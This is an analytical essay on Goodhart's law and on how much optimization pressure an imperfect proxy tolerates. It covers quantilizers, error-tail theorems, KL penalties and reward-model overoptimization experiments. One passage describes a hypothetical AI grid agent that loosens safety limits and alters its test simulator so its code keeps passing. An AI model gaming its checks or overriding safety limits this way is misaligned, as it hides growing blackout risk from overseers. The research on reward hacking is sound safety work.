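Adjusting the forecasts can change which plan is chosen when some forecasts are more reliable than others. Suppose the true values of plans have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. A familiar design has a forecast of 2 with an error variance of 0.25, so its adjusted value is 2/1.25 = 1.6. A novel design has a forecast of 4 with an error variance of 3, so its adjusted value is 4/4 = 1. A company that relies on the raw forecasts builds the novel factory and gives up 0.6 on average, though it still does better than it would with a typical plan.

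### How hard it is to make a good proxy fail

John Wentworth's *Constructing Goodhart* starts with the challenge of finding a model in which optimizing something almost right gives worse results than not optimizing at all. Wentworth considers this surprisingly difficult. Under a wide range of assumptions, noise alone doesn't produce this result, and he quotes John Maxwell's advice that with roughly constant, unrelated noise "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy".

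Wentworth's own model is based on an old story about Soviet nail factories, which had to produce as many nails as possible and turned out masses of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number of nails, their size and their strength. Buying more machines affects only the number, so the nail count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. The shape of the mold affects both number and size, so a manager who chooses molds by nail count will pick smaller ones and get more nails that are less useful.

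Even this doesn't guarantee harm. If the factory starts with a random mold, the mold is as likely to be too big as too small, and shrinking one that is too big improves both the number and the size of the nails. Harm becomes a risk when the factory is already at a Pareto optimum, where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. Wentworth expects most real organizations to be near such a point, because people quickly adopt any change that has no downside. Pushing for more nails from there may still help overall for a while if the factory was making too few, but eventually the losses outweigh the gains.

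An example from the comments on his post shows how the effect of maximizing a proxy depends on the starting point. Let the true value be V = x + y and the proxy be U = x, and allow any point where x² + y² is at most 2. V is highest at (1, 1), where it equals 2. U is highest at (1.41, 0), where V is 1.41. Maximizing the proxy therefore loses about 0.6 of V for someone who starts at (1, 1), but gains 1.41 on average for someone who would otherwise have picked a random point in the circle, where V averages zero.

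Wentworth's reassurance about random starting points therefore doesn't apply to a system that starts from what skilled people already do. Engineers' plans reflect years of compromise between output, safety and cost, including considerations that no one put in the score. These plans are much closer to (1, 1) than to a random point.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) that some results that look like clear failures of a proxy are the best available. He describes a robot that can move one square left or right each turn. People want it to spend its time either at the left end or at the right end, and it can't find out which. Suppose it gives the left end a probability of 51%. Given what it knows, its best policy is to go left and stay there, even though such a tiny difference in probability seems a poor reason to ignore the right end completely.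 If each turn at the correct end earns one point, 100 turns at the left end earn 51 points on average, while dividing the time equally earns less than 50 because the robot loses turns crossing the middle.

Armstrong thinks people fear such lopsided results because they know something about their values that the score omits. Most people think a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. If each extra turn at one end were worth slightly less than the turn before, the robot's best policy would be to keep going back and forth.

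Armstrong concludes that Goodhart effects are not much to fear under four conditions. The system must weigh all the candidate objectives by their probability rather than adopt only the most likely one. It must put them on a common scale so that the easily satisfied ones don't take all its effort. It must account for diminishing returns. And the true objective must be among the candidates without an unfairly low probability, which he considers the hardest condition to ensure. A learning method that favors simple explanations will tend to give the true objective too low a probability, because human values are complicated. If none of the factory software's candidate objectives mentions the river, averaging them won't protect the river.

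### Four meanings of "accurate"

An objective can be accurate in at least four ways, and not all of them make strong selection safe.

Strong selection is not made safe by a proxy that is right on average over ordinary options. Correlation across the base distribution measures this kind of accuracy, which is the easiest kind to test. Suppose a million plans have a correlation of 0.9 between U and V, and ten of them are replaced with plans that poison the river, each with a U of 10 and a V of −20. The correlation falls only to about 0.896, and a company that studied 1,000 random plans would have a 99% chance of seeing none of the ten. Yet a maximizer is certain to pick one of them, because no ordinary plan has a U close to 10.

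A proxy U may instead be accurate in the sense that it ranks all options in the same order as the true objective V. In this sense, the claim is nearly a tautology, because the option that ranks highest on U also ranks highest on V. The only complication is that "all options" has to include gambles, since two scores can rank every certain outcome identically and still rank gambles differently.

A proxy may also be accurate only about its highest-scoring options, which are among the best even if it ranks the rest badly. That is enough for a maximizer that finds those options. For example, a program that accepts only valid mathematical proofs doesn't have to distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones. But this accuracy doesn't guarantee good results from a weaker search, which may stop at a high-scoring option below the very top that the proxy misjudges.

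Finally, a proxy may measure the task accurately but leave out side effects. A forecast could predict every factory's output exactly without covering what the factories do to the river. Strong selection on such a score isn't safe, and predicting output more accurately won't make it safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and the results of simulated tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code continues to pass. The count of outages is correct throughout, while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

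### How rarely a proxy is free of mistakes

Mathematical results on proxies seem to make the proxy view much less comforting. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ever ranks one policy (a rule for how a system acts) above another when the true objective ranks them the other way.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

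No such omission is safe once the robot can choose freely among random mixtures of behavior. Suppose the true objective places some policy 60% of the way from the worst to the best, and the proxy places it 70% of the way. The proxy then ranks that policy above a lottery with a 65% chance of the best policy and a 35% chance of the worst, but the true objective ranks it below. Any difference in strength of preference, however slight, produces such a reversal. Skalse and colleagues prove that, unless the proxy or the true objective rates all policies the same, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy score doesn't avoid the problem. For a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist, but natural simplifications are often hackable.

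Defenders of this view reply that one reversed pair is very weak grounds for calling a proxy unsafe. In the normal-distribution example, the score puts about 14% of random pairs of plans in the wrong order when its correlation with true value is 0.9, and a third of them when the correlation is 0.5. Both proxies are hackable on many pairs of plans, but selecting harder on either one raises the average true value.

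Skalse and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their definition as arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts harmless reversals, such as when a policy would solve climate change but score badly at washing dishes. A dishwashing robot is unlikely to discover such a policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They call a correlated proxy hackable only if maximizing it gives a worse true result than the policy the system started from. Under this definition, which draws the distinction a company would care about, the proxy is hackable in the version with ten poisonous plans but not in the purely normal example.

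The theorem still means that nobody can certify a realistic proxy by showing that it makes no mistakes. A safety argument has to show that the mistakes are small or lie where the search won't reach, but often they are large and within its reach. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) found that in a wide range of simulated environments, optimizing an imperfect proxy often reduced true performance after a critical point.

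### Objectives that leave out things people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that optimizes a proxy covering only some of the attributes people value. In the model, more of each attribute is better, but limited resources force tradeoffs. If the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could sacrifice a little of that attribute and use the freed resources to improve its proxy score.

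Their main example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their score includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total of the quantities is 20, with each at 5. The score is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, the total rises at first and later falls below its starting level, whichever two quantities the score includes.

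Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can end up arbitrarily badly off. This requires that going further in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that these conditions don't settle whether maximizing the proxy leaves people worse off than they already were. In Neth's example, the true objective V is x + y, the proxy U is x, neither quantity can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Maximizing the proxy gives a V of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who starts at (3, 3), where V is 6, but a small gain for someone who starts at (2, 2), where V is 4. The conditions also exclude any true objective with a lower bound.

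Neth suggests a condition that fits the worry better. Maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now if the proxy omits an attribute so important that any possible world with the minimum of it is worse than the present one. An academic department that rewards only the number of publications would meet this condition if no quantity of papers could make up for their insignificance. The condition plausibly holds for clean water and for much else that a factory score might leave out.

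A defender of the proxy view can accept all these results, because they concern incomplete objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that if the objective is complete, the assumption that better optimization produces more value is "surely justified". They also prove that an incomplete score can be enough if the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. A suitably chosen score then changes only when the true value does, so every gain in the score is a gain in true value. If people also replace the score at regular intervals as their priorities change, the process leads to the best possible state in their model.

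Neth points out that these remedies require a lot of knowledge. To keep an attribute constant, a system must be able to detect changes in it, and people usually resort to a proxy because they can't measure everything that matters. Updating the score also works only if the system doesn't interfere with the update.

A complete objective might be impossible to write down. Marklund and colleagues calculated how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to pursue it without catastrophe. Their lower bound is

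information ≥ (1/p) × D

where p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. The factor of 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective has to identify many alternatives. For an agent that writes software, Marklund and colleagues think that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of them.

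They emphasize that catastrophe in their model results from extraordinary competence, since random behavior is safe. The competent agent is dangerous because its objective contains too little information about what people want. The same agent would be safe if it maximized the true objective, so the result doesn't show that strong optimization is dangerous in itself.

The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People's preferences don't fit this assumption, because someone who objects to a poisoned river objects to it in every future that contains one, and can say so in a sentence. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the number of bits could remain enormous if outcomes within a group tend to be achievable or unachievable together. That condition is reasonable for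 narrow groups of nearly identical futures. It is less reasonable for a broad group such as all futures with a clean river, because at least one of them is achievable in almost any environment. The futures in a broad group also vary widely in value, so a short rule about the river still leaves most of what people want unspecified.

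## How much selection a given accuracy allows

If nobody can write a complete objective, the score will be wrong about some plans, and the company still has to decide how hard to search with it. On a middle view between the strength view and the proxy view, the safe amount of selection depends on what people know about these errors: how large they are on average, how common enormous ones are, and whether they tend to fall on the worst plans. Ten bits of selection could therefore be unsafe with one score even if more than thirty would be safe with another.

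### When only the average error is known

Taylor worked out a version of this view for someone who knows only a limit on the average error. Suppose the absolute difference between U and V averages at most k over the base distribution. The company doesn't know which plans the score misjudges, so it prepares for the errors to fall where they would hurt it most. Only overrating matters in that case, since an underrated plan turns out better than its score.

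Let π be any way of choosing plans. If it makes plan a t times as likely as the engineers do, then π(a) = t × p(a). The score could overrate this plan by as much as k/p(a), because an error of that size on this plan alone brings the average to p(a) × k/p(a) = k. The expected loss would then be

π(a) × k/p(a) = t × k

The same average error would cause a smaller loss on a plan with a smaller multiplier, and spreading it over several plans can't increase the loss. So the worst possible loss is k times the largest multiplier that π gives to any plan.

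The company now wants the highest average score it can get without making any plan more than t times as likely. It should raise the highest-scoring plan to that limit, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This is exactly a quantilizer with q = 1/t, which is why MIRI describes quantilizing as the best strategy among those that limit cost in this way. Its guarantee is

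average V ≥ (average U of the top q) − k/q

Suppose the average error k is 0.01 and the company will accept a loss of at most 1. Then q can be as small as 0.01, which is 6.6 bits of selection. If better forecasts halve k, q can also halve, which allows one more bit. In general, for a tolerated loss L, the limit is log₂(L/k) bits. With L = 1, selecting at 20 bits requires an average error of about one in a million, and 30 bits requires about one in a billion.

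The worst case can happen. In the earlier example, ten poisonous plans in a million each have a U of 10 and a V of −20. If the score is exactly right about the rest, the average error is 0.0003. To hold the expected loss to 1 or less, the company has to keep at least the top 300 plans. Those include all ten poisonous plans, so a random draw has a 1 in 30 chance of picking one, and the expected loss is exactly 1. If there were only five poisonous plans, the company could narrow its selection to the top 150.

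The company can look for the q with the best guarantee instead of choosing a tolerated loss in advance. The table assumes that k = 0.01 and that scores, measured in standard deviations from the average plan, follow a normal distribution.

| Share kept (q) | Bits | Average score | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.026 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
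| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 3.4 | 10 | −6.6 |

The guarantee is highest when q is about 0.026. Halving k lowers the best q to about 0.014, which is nearly one more bit of selection. In the last row the guarantee is negative, so if building nothing is worth zero, a cautious company would rather build nothing than select that hard. Taylor's version of the problem includes the option to build nothing.

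Strength matters, since each extra bit of selection doubles the possible loss. But the loss is also proportional to k, and if k were zero there would be no limit on selection. The result therefore fits the proxy view's account of where harm comes from, but it also gives people who can't get k to zero a reason to limit strength.

The limit can also be far too strict. In the earlier example with normally distributed noise and a correlation of 0.9, the average error is about 0.36. Under Taylor's formula, the company would keep almost half the plans, with a guaranteed value below 0.1. Yet a plan at the one-in-a-million cutoff is worth about 4.3 on average. The limit is so strict because the formula has to allow for errors concentrated where they do the most harm, and ordinary noise isn't concentrated that way.

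### Letting measured reliability set q

To use Taylor's rule, the company needs to know k, the average error. Sampling can't establish it unless something limits the size of a single error, because one plan in a trillion with an error of a trillion would add 1 to the average and almost certainly not turn up in a sample. Suppose the company can rule out errors above 30. If it studies n random plans and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the average error is below about 3 × 30/n. Lowering that bound to 0.01 takes 9,000 plans, and each further bit of selection doubles the number needed.

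In 2023 Jeremy Gillen proposed a system that uses this kind of measurement to set how strongly it optimizes. The system learns a probability distribution over possible true objectives rather than a single score. Its developers test the distribution on labeled examples kept out of training and use the results to calculate a generalization bound, an upper limit on the distribution's average error over plans from the same source. The system then picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across all objectives compatible with the bound.

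The system selects harder as the bound gets tighter. In Gillen's toy examples, which had 40 possible policies, the effective q ranged from 0.63 to 0.02, or from 0.7 to 5.6 bits of selection. The best policy was often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also dropped the very top of the ranking, where the estimates were too uncertain to trust.

Generalization bounds are usually loose. Gillen cites one that limits the error of a program for reading handwritten digits to about 16%, when the estimated true error is 1.8%. Under Taylor's rule, overestimating the error ninefold reduces the allowable selection by about three bits. More seriously, the bound covers only plans like the ones in the test, so it gives no information about situations that had no chance of appearing there. Gillen also expects the method to restrict a system's abilities enough to tempt developers to bypass it.

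### Correlation and the size of errors

A company that knows something about the spread of the errors, as well as their average, can select harder. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the correlation r between the proxy and the true objective under the base distribution. A given correlation limits the average squared error. Because squaring makes an error of 1,000 count a million times as much as an error of 1, this limit allows far fewer enormous errors than a limit on the average error would.

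They prove that for any policy that takes only options the base distribution could produce,

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where both gains are in standard deviations. The last symbol is the chi-squared divergence. To calculate it, we average the multiplier π(a)/p(a) over the options the policy picks, then subtract one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same multiplier, so a plan that becomes a million times likelier contributes a million to one average and only 20 bits to the other.

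Every option a quantilizer can pick has a multiplier of 1/q, so its chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1, or 99 at q = 0.01. The possible loss grows with the square root of this divergence, and so roughly with the square root of 1/q. Halving √(1 − r²), which measures the part of the score's spread unrelated to V, therefore allows about two more bits of selection, compared with one if the loss grew with 1/q.

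If scores are normally distributed and r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain is largest, at about 0.6 standard deviations, when the company keeps about the top 20% of plans. At r = 0.99, the company can keep only the top 3% or 4%, for a guaranteed gain of about 1.5 standard deviations. If r is below 1, the guarantee doesn't allow unlimited selection, because the square root of 1/q eventually outgrows any normally distributed score as q shrinks.

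In training, the formula becomes a penalty with a weight proportional to √(1 − r²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that when the proxy is weakly correlated, this penalty keeps the system close to its starting behavior.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried such penalties in several simulations, including one in which a program gives insulin to people with diabetes. The proxy put saving money on insulin ahead of the patients' health. The starting policy had a true score of about −73,000, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. Penalizing drift in individual doses never beat the starting policy, because slightly smaller doses each time add up to very different glucose levels. A chi-squared penalty on the glucose levels and doses together raised the score to about −48,000, compared with −43,000 from training directly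 on the true objective. The difference between the two penalties supports Taylor's warning about repeated decisions.

### Light and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues studied what happens as selection gets stronger without limit. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and assume for these theorems that X is independent of V. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

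If the probability of an error falls faster than any exponential curve as the error gets larger, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the plans above a cutoff grows without limit as the cutoff rises. Normally distributed errors meet the condition on errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently lighter than theirs, this average eventually falls back to the average V of the whole base distribution.

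The difference comes from how plans get very high scores. With normal curves, very high scores come much more often from fairly good plans with fairly lucky errors than from mediocre plans with extraordinary errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most often comes from a single huge error, which is no evidence of the plan's quality.

In the next table, V is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One column uses normally distributed errors, and the other uses errors that exceed x with probability 1/(1 + x)³. Both kinds of error have a variance of 0.75.

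| Share of plans kept | Bits | Average V, normal errors | Average V, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2.8% | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.08% | 10.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| One in a million | 20 | 3.7 | 0.03 |

Two scores can have errors with the same spread and still allow very different amounts of selection. A company that kept about a tenth of the plans couldn't tell the two scores apart by their results. At 20 bits of selection, which means keeping about one plan in a million, one score yields superb factories and the other yields average ones.

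Supporters of the strength view can cite the last column, where the score never changes and additional selection alone destroys the gain. But the same amount of selection does no such damage in the neighboring column. Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", but the company ends up with a typical engineer's plan, which is not a disaster. The outcome is worse when the base distribution is itself dangerous, as it might be for a very capable system that nobody has yet trained to behave well.

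Other combinations of tails fall between these cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a true objective spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, selection raises the average of the true objective at first, but further selection makes no difference. With power-law errors, which have heavy tails, the average rises and later falls back to where it started.

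For the power-law case, they give a rough rule for when to stop. If the correlation between the score and the true objective is ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the company should keep at least the top 48%, and at 0.99, at least the top 14%. To safely keep only the top 1%, it would need a correlation of 0.99995.

The limit is looser when V also has a heavy tail, because extremely good plans are then common enough to compete with extremely overrated ones. In one such example of theirs, the harmful effect appeared only at around 22 bits. When V's tail is the heavier of the two, the score is a better guide among the top plans than it is overall.

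### Why a small divergence gives no protection

Heavy tails cause a different problem for the KL penalties used to train language models. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from that distribution is arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem doesn't assume independence.

For example, with the heavy-tailed errors in the table, about one plan in a billion has an error above 1,000. If the software copies the engineers 99% of the time and picks one of these plans the other 1%, its average score rises by about 15 and the divergence is about 0.2 bits. It could instead pick plans with errors above a million, which are about one in 10¹⁸, once in every 100,000 decisions. The average score would still rise by about 15, but the divergence would be less than a thousandth of a bit.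 The average V hardly changes in either case.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make a plan at most 100 times as likely as the engineers would. It can't reproduce either policy, because the first makes the plans it favors about ten million times as likely, and the second about ten trillion times. The multiplier grows without limit as the plans get rarer, so any fixed cap rules out the whole family of policies.

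However, the cap does not preserve the benefit of selection. A quantilizer keeps the plans above a cutoff, so the last column of the table also gives its results as q shrinks. When q is one in a million, its average V is 0.03, and no rule about multipliers can improve on that, because the plans it keeps are not very good. The company would have done better with a larger q.

Training might not find the policies that exploit KL penalties. Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are only one way to score highly. They think that under an ordinary penalty, score and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, possibly along with V. They are more worried about training with a fixed limit on divergence, where lowering the quality of ordinary answers can allow more extreme errors within the limit.

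Capping the score would prevent the failure, but it can introduce another error. A stock-trading system should pursue profit, and profits are heavy-tailed. If developers cap its reward, it has no reason to prefer an enormous gain to a large one, and a matching floor would give it no reason to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Tests of real reward models

To find out which kind of tail occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, the units of text that language models process, and had Starling score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

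Sixteen thousand samples reach only about 14 bits into the tail. The direct search for high-scoring text described earlier went much further and also found no enormous rewards, but it covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Both tests also measured scores instead of errors, because measuring the error requires knowing V. The light-tailed scores make it likely that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it.

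Other researchers have found that optimizing reward models too hard lowers true performance, so light tails alone don't seem to be enough for these reward models to tolerate strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of V. The features that let text exploit a flaw in a reward model may also make the text bad.

### Errors that depend on the true objective

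The reassuring theorems' conclusions can fail if the error depends even slightly on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V has a standard normal distribution. The score's error is normally distributed with a variance of 4 for plans with V between −1 and 1, and zero for all other plans. This score is more accurate than one with the same noise for every plan, but it allows much less selection.

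To score 10, a plan needs either a V of 10 or a V of at most 1 with a very lucky error. The second kind is far more common, so the average V of the top plans can't rise much above 1. The limit should be 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues give it, because plans with a V close to 1 need the least luck. With equal noise on every plan, the average V would have grown without limit. Making the score perfect for excellent plans removed the lucky errors that had helped them reach high scores.

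Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence in two settings. When V and the error are jointly normal, dependence changes the rate of improvement but not its direction. For a high cutoff u, the average V of the plans above it is about

u × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of V, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. They assume that V varies more than the error does, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption it can turn negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of true value. But a score like this is negatively correlated with V even among ordinary plans, and a modest sample would reveal the problem.

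Their heavy-tailed setting is more troubling. V is never below zero and averages 1, and the least valuable plans tend to have the largest errors. In one version, about one plan in 10,000 scores above 100, and those plans have an average V of about 0.0001, so selecting for high scores yields the worst plans available.

Majka and El-Mhamdi report that V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This counterintuitive result arises because they compare plans at the same cutoff, which fewer plans reach when the tail is lighter. The difference disappears when selection is measured in bits. Far enough into the tail, the average V roughly equals the share of plans kept for every version of the error.

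Harder selection can also do unlimited damage, even when the score's average error is low for every kind of plan. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of V. But the error's tail is slightly heavier for worse plans, so the very highest scores come increasingly from terrible ones, and the average V of the selected plans falls without limit as selection gets harder.

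Taylor's limit still holds in this case. For any fixed q, the loss is at most k/q, and it becomes infinite only as q goes to zero. A company that knew k and chose q accordingly would be safe, and a maximizer would not be.

Both examples favor the strength view more than the independent cases do, because selection causes active harm in them and the same score does little damage if the search stops early. Yet the harm still comes from the score, and from a particular part of it, which suggests where more accuracy would help. Checking for extreme overrating among the worst plans would do more for safety than reducing the average error everywhere, and perfecting the score for excellent plans could backfire.

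El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation system in which each of 100,000 candidate programs picks content for a user whose tastes drift toward what they have already seen. The score underestimates this drift, but its correlation with the true objective is still 0.8. The highest-scoring program scores 61,099 but reaches only 986 on the true objective, while the best program reaches 56,539. They present this as a suggestive example, not as proof that real systems behave this way, but it shows how one wrong assumption can lead to very large errors when a program changes its own audience.

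### Deciding when to stop

Developers can also monitor a search as it runs and stop it when the proxy becomes untrustworthy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* includes a stopping rule based on geometry. Each policy is a point in a space, and its coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Each objective increases fastest in one direction in this space. The rule uses θ, the largest angle that developers think could separate the proxy's direction from the true objective's.

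At first, training can move straight along the proxy's direction, which raises V as long as θ is below 90 degrees. When it reaches a boundary, where no policy lies further in that direction, it has to turn, and each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction. If its path is now at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true objective's direction could be as large as φ + θ. Once this sum passes 90 degrees, V may be falling while the proxy score is still rising.

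So developers should stop when the score gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its maximum rate. If θ is 10 degrees, they can continue until progress slows to about 17% of that rate. If θ is 45 degrees, they have to stop at about 71%.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated objectives. V rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule. V never fell when the rule was used, but stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. This loss occurs because the rule guards against every objective within the angle θ, most of which would have kept improving. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection at all.

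Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone will have the numbers such rules require for general-purpose AI. They argue that even a perfectly written objective would leave some error, because models have finite capacity and data and their training is imperfect, and that nobody can tell beforehand how much optimization will make that error harmful. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization itself.

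Maier and colleagues also consider harmful selection the plausible default, since the conditions for good outcomes are narrow. The theorems don't support this, because they describe the results of each kind of error but not how likely a real system is to have each kind. The only direct tests described here found mostly light tails. The argument for caution holds even if harmful selection isn't the default, because not knowing whether the tail is light is reason enough not to rely on it.

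But the right limit on optimization depends on the same errors. By Taylor's formula, 20 bits of selection risk a loss of about 1 if the average error is one in a million, and about 10,000 if it is 0.01. Developers who can't measure the average error can't tell which of these losses a 20-bit limit would risk.

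## What happens when AI systems are selected harder

Developers usually can't measure a score's errors because they have no V to compare the score with. Researchers can get around this by choosing one model to serve as V, the true objective. They train a weaker score to imitate it, optimize the weaker score, and check the results against the original model. They can then vary how hard they search while keeping the score fixed, and vary the score while keeping the search fixed. An experiment needs to do both to tell the strength view from the proxy view, because both views predict worse results from searching harder with a flawed score.

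### A stand-in for human judgment

Much later work copies the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its V was the score given by a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. For each pair of answers to a written instruction, the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer as better. Gao and colleagues trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then used the proxies to improve the answers of a GPT-3 series language model.

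The experiments optimized the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

One question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest on a 12-million-parameter proxy. Out of 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which had almost four times the sponge's proxy score and a negative gold score. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, whose gold score was slightly above the sponge's. The gold model's scores for riddles are therefore imperfect too, and results on a single question vary erratically, but the averages over many questions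 follow smooth curves.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, using natural logarithms. The average gold score R, measured from the starting model's average, is then close to

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes how quickly optimization pays off at first and β how quickly the benefit disappears. The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero when d is twice as large. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at 9 bits of divergence and the whole gain is gone at 36 bits. Halving β moves the peak itself out to 36 bits and doubles its height.

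Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 16 bits of selection, and it still fit the data.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size, so the curve's peak, at d = exp(α/β − 1), came later and higher as proxies grew. Raising α/β from 2 to 3 moves the peak from about 11 bits of divergence to about 79.

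More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the later losses, although α and β followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than guessing. Training a proxy on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training it four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

The number of bits alone does not seem to determine the damage, because a better proxy makes a difference at a given strength. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage, so Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods. A model can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the score, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect.

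They also expected a more capable language model to exploit the proxy sooner. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about the effect of capability.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps. The regressional form can't explain the decline, because selecting on a score with normally distributed, independent noise keeps raising V.

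A post by OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning usually reaches around 14 bits of divergence before performance on the true objective starts to fall. OpenAI hoped that better reward models and training methods would allow much more optimization before that decline, as someone who blames the proxy would expect.

In the experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, models trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, this kind of mild optimization can stop a system before its gold score starts to fall, but can't raise the highest score it reaches.

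Replacing the proxy partway through might raise it. Suppose developers split the training into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, every stage covers d/k and the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then k times as far away. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

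### How much data another bit needs

The same rise and fall appears in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but the comparisons still act as a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also describes these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

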